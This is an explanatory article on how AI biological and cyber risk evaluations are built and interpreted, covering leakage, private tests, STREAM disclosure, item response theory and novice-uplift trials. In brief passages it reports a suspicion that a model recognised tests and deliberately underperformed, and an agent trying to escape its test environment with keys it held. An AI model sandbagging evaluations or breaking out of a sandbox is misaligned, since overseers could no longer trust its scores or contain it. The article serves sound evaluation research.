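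Questions written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data, but later models may have trained on them. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that detection methods can find past leaks but can't guarantee that a benchmark will stay clean. Replacing questions is also expensive. WMDP's questions cost at least $54 each, and at that rate each new edition of 500 questions would cost at least $27,000. A new edition may also be harder than the old one, so evaluators need to run some older models on it before they can compare scores across editions.

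Blocking web access keeps comparisons fair and prevents a model from finding answers during the test, as happened with BrowseComp. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The model had web search in the original run, but the models it was compared with did not. The extra 2.4 points may have come from looking up ordinary facts rather than leaked answers. A person trying to cause harm would also have web access, so a score with search is informative too, as long as evaluators label it and check the model's searches for copies of the test.

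Evaluators can go further and use questions whose answers nobody has published. OpenAI did this in Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in the system card for GPT-6.2, its November 2026 model. According to the card, as quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. In each trial, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

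In a harmless version, an evaluator might tell the model that a dairy had compared two yoghurt cultures, and the model might estimate a 70% chance that the first one set faster. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and the result. If the first culture set faster, the score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If it didn't, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

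Unpublished results rule out simple memorisation but not informed guessing. Scientists tend to test ideas they expect to work. If 15 of 21 hypotheses turned out to be right, a model that answered 71% every time would get a Brier score of about 0.20 without using any biology, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The sample is also small enough that, with one hypothesis per result, coin flips would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the time. Once the academics publish their papers, later models can train on the answers. Bio-Probe tests whether a model could help researchers choose hypotheses, which is only indirectly related to harm.

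### What secrecy costs

Private questions on hazardous subjects keep dangerous information out of circulation as well as out of training data. But outsiders can't audit them the way FutureHouse audited Humanity's Last Exam.

Ho and Berg complained in 2025 that companies disclose too little about most of their biological evaluations for readers to know what the tests measure. Their main example is Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. The threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of people using only the internet. They scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic's report did not give the range of possible scores, and the company had not published the marking rubric.

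Publishing the rubric might have helped someone plan an attack, and Ho and Berg accept that companies face real trade-offs. But they see no such danger in publishing the range of scores, saying who did the red-teaming or describing how testers got the best performance out of the model. They add that companies may have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities or test for them too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Readers therefore have to trust the company, which has the most to gain from a reassuring result. Private tests also prevent comparisons between companies. Ho and Berg could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although they considered the two companies' models about equally capable.

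Sometimes the findings are dangerous to publish. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. The company published little beyond the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at open-ended threat ideas, and said that specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights. This is a better reason for secrecy than leakage, because a developer can replace a leaked question but can't withdraw a dangerous idea. Still, the only evidence readers have is a sentence or two summarizing the judgment of two people.

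### Outside testers, sample items and STREAM

One partial solution is for an independent group to write the questions, keep them private and run them on models from several companies. SecureBio does this for biology. It had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes similar tests of the next model before that model's release in June 2026. An outside tester has less reason than the developer to want a low score, and its results show how rival models compare on the same questions.

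Outside tests also have limits. Ho and Berg found that third parties tested models less often than the companies did and did not always get the newest ones before release. In two cases, the third parties did not name the models they had tested. Outside testers can also disagree. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology on GPT-6.2, SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and scores on OpenAI's own tests for its "High" risk level fell slightly. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. The results may also differ because the tests measured different things, since Sequitur's involved weeks of simulated laboratory work. Because the tasks are private, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

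Developers can also publish a few sample items. Readers can then see whether the questions resemble quiz questions or real laboratory problems, especially if the developer picks the items at random instead of choosing the best ones. Readers learn much less about whether the answer keys are correct. Even if ten random items all have correct keys, up to about 26% of the keys in the full set could still be wrong (at 95% confidence).

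*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a six-part standard that aims to get developers to disclose more without publishing whole tests. People from research and policy groups including METR, SecureBio and GovAI wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

| Part | What a developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat that the test concerns, the results that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample item with a response |
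| Construction and grading | The number and type of items, how the marking criteria were written and checked, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to get the best performance |
| Model performance | Typical or maximum scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
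| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none and what the comparison was instead |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions for future models, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

When a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including that body's statement in the report. The body could confirm that a rubric exists and makes sense without releasing it. STREAM would also have exposed the gap in Anthropic's threshold, because it calls for reports to state which results would count as dangerous.

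STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could meet every requirement with a poor benchmark. Its summary checklist also has no separate question about leakage. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests what to add, including how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training, what access the auditors had, and how often their detection method raises false alarms.

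## What low and high scores show about real danger

Even when a benchmark is sound, private and fully reported, the developer still has to decide what its score implies about danger. Ho and Berg consider a low score on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds very little risk, but they call a high score "highly ambiguous".

The benchmarks mostly test knowledge that a person would need to cause harm but that isn't enough on its own. A low score can therefore be stronger evidence against danger than a high score is for it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 models could substantially help a beginner do harm, and that 190 of them score high on a benchmark. Of the other 800, 480 also score high, because answering the questions is easier than guiding someone through the work.

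| | Could help | Could not help | Share that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| Low score | 10 | 320 | 3% |

Before seeing the score, an evaluator would estimate a 20% chance that a given model could help. After a low score, the estimate falls to 3%, while after a high score it rises only to 28%.

People are also tempted to conclude more from a high score than the test measured. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) illustrates this with a geography question. Many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos from memory could pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Batalis, a biochemist, suggests treating an evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims that supports.

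### What a low score assumes

The 3% figure holds only if dangerous models rarely score low. If 60 of the 200 dangerous models scored low, a low score would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 16% (60 out of 380).

A dangerous model can score low because it refuses questions, or because it recognises a test and deliberately answers badly. Deliberate failure is harder to spot than refusal because the wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes.

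A model can score below its real ability because of poor prompting or a lack of tools or time. For example, a lower token limit would have hidden some of Mythos Preview's ability in the simulated network attack. Users can also find better methods after release. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, points out that other developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A low score that was accurate at release can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

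The grading also has to be fair, since a harsh autograder or wrong answer keys would lower the score. Finally, the test has to cover something the attacker in question would need. A low score on routine laboratory problems is reassuring about beginners, but less so about a team of specialists, who can solve those problems themselves and might want a model's help with a new design.

### Saturation and item response theory

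For several years, companies could point to biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts to help rule out serious risk. METR argues that they no longer can, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered two of the three most commonly used public biology benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP, largely saturated, but not the third, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

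Saturation means that the leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer tells them apart. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an analysis of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, draws the line at 90%. It also fits curves to the best scores over time, and these level off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wrong answer keys could produce ceilings like these. (The same method gives a coding test a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible, so the estimates are rough.)

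Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, explains why high scores carry so little information. It places models and items on one scale and relates them by the formula

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gets the item right, $\theta$ (theta) is the model's ability, and $b$ is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, $a$, is how sharply $P$ depends on ability, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and $P$ is 50%.

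On an item with $a = 1$, a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability rises by one unit, that chance rises to 73%. The same improvement takes a model that already gets the item right 98% of the time to about 99.3%. Equal improvements in ability therefore raise the first model's success rate by 23 percentage points and the second's by just over 1.

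The information that an item provides about a model's ability is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P).$$

At 50% this is 0.25 for an item with $a = 1$, and at 98% it is 0.0196, about one-thirteenth as much.

| Chance of a right answer | Information per item | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |

An item that a model gets right 2% of the time gives as little information as one it gets right 98% of the time, so a benchmark can be too hard to be useful as well as too easy.

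*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis for AI benchmarks and tries it on its own logic tasks. Most of the tasks separated middling models very well and several separated the best ones, but none was particularly good at separating much weaker models. An average score would have hidden these differences between tasks. The method can also expose faulty items, because an item with a wrong answer key tends to have a low or negative $a$, meaning that stronger models do no better on it than weaker ones, or even do worse.

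The theory assumes that items are independent once ability is taken into account. Ten questions about the same scientific paper break this assumption, because a model that misreads the paper may fail all ten, and the analysis would then treat those failures as ten pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. The simple formula also ignores guessing and treats ability as a single number. $\theta$ measures ability on these items only, so even a precise estimate can be a poor guide to danger.

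### Gains that an average hides

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, which RAND published in August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied item response theory to benchmarks of biological knowledge that has both beneficial and harmful uses. They examined what AI can do now that it could not do before. Many of the tasks were uninformative, but a set of harder ones still distinguishes between models. Models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that could matter for real risks.

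Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. An older model answers 98% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones correctly, scoring 82.4% overall. A newer model does no better on the easy items but answers half of the hard ones correctly, scoring 88.4%. A developer who looked only at the total would see a 6-point gain on a nearly saturated test and miss the 30-point gain on the hard items.

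An average score that barely changes is weak evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than the last. Scores on the hard items are more informative, but Ellison and colleagues describe the relevance of those tasks to real risks as theorized. Benchmark data can show that a model has improved at the tasks, but can't confirm that relevance.

Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that models were rapidly outpacing tests built around isolated tasks, such as staged hacking challenges. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's AI agents had surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, the company had concluded that the benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless".

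Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts, and an ordinary user of the underlying models might not have matched their results. Still, Slater says the tests cover only the fundamentals and are very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment, and he doesn't claim that high scores prove danger. He wants future tests to use longer attacks in realistic systems and to measure how much effort or money an attack takes.

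Several groups have started to build such tests. Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released one in late June 2026 that covers offensive tasks such as reaching a restricted network. More realistic tests bring a new difficulty, because agents may try to break out of the closed environment they run in. Slater says Armadin has seen an agent try this with keys it had access to.

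### Beating every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% on VCT and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, well above the virologists' average of 22.1%. o3 beat 94% of the experts. A year later, SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken it. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that.

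The expert comparison is therefore saturated, even though the score is far from 100%. A better model that scored 70% would still be in the 100th percentile. The percentile is also based on only about three dozen experts, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, so the difference between beating 94% of them and beating all of them is about two people.

Most of those experts answered only part of the test, so their individual scores are imprecise. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. That person might know more than the model or might have been given two questions that happened to suit them.

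GPT-5.5's own score is less precise than it looks. SecureBio reports it as 52.0% ± 0.3%, based on at least ten runs. But every run used the same 322 questions, so the spread between runs can't show how much the score depends on which questions SecureBio happened to write. If the 322 are a random sample of possible virology questions, the 95% margin from sampling alone is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{322}} \approx 0.055,$$

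or about 5.5 points either way. The model's accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 46.5% to 57.5%, and running the test a thousand times would not narrow that range. Only more questions would. (Experts chose the questions deliberately, so even this range is only a rough guide.)

The small spread suggests that GPT-5.5 gets mostly the same questions right in each run. If it had an independent 52% chance on every question in every run, the standard error of a ten-run average would be larger, at about 0.9 points.

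The 5.5-point margin matters when evaluators want to estimate how a model would do on virology problems in general. But when they compare two models on the same questions, an unusually easy set helps both, so much of the sampling error cancels out. Evaluators can therefore show that one model is better than another more easily than they can show how good either is.

### Novices with a computer

All of these scores describe a model working alone, but a person trying to cause harm would have to ask it the right questions and act on the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how novices perform when they use the models. The researchers, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave them tasks from eight benchmarks. Participants worked either with only the internet or with access to several leading models of the time,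 including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Ten people without science backgrounds worked through questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding or long-form task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which put them ahead of the experts. The table gives the results on five of the benchmarks, with dashes for missing figures.

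| Test | Novices with AI | Experts with internet | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | – | 10.7% |

The AI figures for the human pathogen test and Humanity's Last Exam are averages over several models. The other two appear to be the best model's scores.

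On most of the benchmarks, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with a choice of models. On VCT, o3 had scored 43.8% alone, 16 points more than the novices who could use it. Those novices could have done better by copying its answers. But 83% of participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when comparing models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Scale AI concludes that a model's capability alone doesn't determine the risk, because much depends on how well people use it.

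On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices with AI scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model alone at 21.1%. This could mean that people get more out of a model over a long session than a benchmark does with a single prompt. If so, a low benchmark score would understate the danger. But some of the lead may come from leaked answers, since a few participants found exam questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for the exam early.

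In one long virology design task, AI gave novices no advantage (they scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it), perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper. A faulty prompt and some refusals weaken that result, but it illustrates how the benefit of AI depends on what other resources people have.

In the trial, AI helped beginners score higher on benchmarks. Those scores are still proxies for real danger. Only ten people answered most of the questions, so the results may not hold for other groups. The participants were also paid by the hour with no reward for good answers, so they had less reason to learn how to use the models well than someone planning an attack would.

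### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the larger test in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked there for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet.

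The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in that makes cells glow green. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference is not significant, but the results are consistent with AI halving the rate or more than doubling it.

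The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with only about 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. At a 6% success rate, $P(1-P)$ in the information formula is about 0.056, less than a quarter of its value at 50%. Each group of about 76 people therefore provided roughly as much information about the odds of success as 17 people would have on a task that half of them could complete.

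Other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. On growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. That difference just missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

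This result is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do in a laboratory, but poor evidence that they gave no help at all. It was still lower than experts and experienced forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the task of assembling DNA. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, and then a suitable method of joining them. A person can do this part entirely on a computer, so a language model should be especially useful for it.

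According to the original records, 60 people with AI requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 made the correct DNA. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones, so a lack of hands-on skill may not fully explain why about four out of five of the 56 failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues went through the laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

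| Stage reached by people with AI | Original count | Count from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | – | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the laboratory work, and 12 of them did, so the success rate for that part was up to 41%, rather than 21%. The rate for an average novice may be lower, because people who chose the right pieces might also have been more careful in the laboratory.

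The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes and handled badly written prompts much better. The researchers suggest that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

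That is a reasonable prediction, but it hasn't been shown yet. The counts cover only the group with AI, so they don't show whether people without it chose better or worse. Checking that a newer model gives the right answer to an old prompt also doesn't test whether it can keep a real beginner on course for eight weeks.

### Explaining the gap

By mid-2025, models outscored most virologists on VCT, yet access to them produced no clear benefit in a laboratory trial. Chance may explain part of this gap, since the trial had only about a 36% probability of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

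The comparison with experts also made the models look more reliable than they were. o3 scored 43.8%, twice the experts' average, but still failed more than half the questions. Although VCT's strict marking exaggerates o3's errors, a model can outscore nearly every specialist and still be wrong often enough to ruin a long project. A beginner may spend weeks following bad advice that a specialist might recognise.

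Sceptics of AI-enabled biological attacks tend to favour hands-on skill as the explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work as well as read about it. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that depends heavily on hands-on skill. The notebook analysis also weakens this explanation for the DNA task, because about half of the people who requested materials had gone wrong before bench skill could determine the outcome.

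How the novices used the models probably mattered too. Novices may not have known which details to include, unlike the experts who write benchmark questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model find the problem. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, though this may be because people who were struggling asked for more help.

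These explanations predict different results for a trial with 2026 models. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, more novices should choose the right DNA and more should finish. If the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, they would choose the right DNA and then fail at the lab work. If the problem was how novices use the models, training them to use the same model better should raise success rates. For the DNA task, the evidence so far points mostly to wrong advice and to beginners' difficulty in recognising it. The evidence is less informative about producing the virus, which very few people managed.

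Laboratory trials can also overstate or understate real danger, as Ho and Berg warned before this one took place. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, so an attacker starting from nothing would face more obstacles. But an attacker might also be more determined and could work for longer than eight weeks.

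Trials are also slow. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped lead this one, reports that it took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Benchmarks can cost as much, since METR puts the cost of VCT at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. The time a trial takes is harder to fix, because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running.

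METR proposes running trials about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. So far there has been only one large laboratory trial, and its participants could switch between models with different scores. Nobody can yet say how many more novices would succeed if a model's VCT score rose from 44% to 52%.
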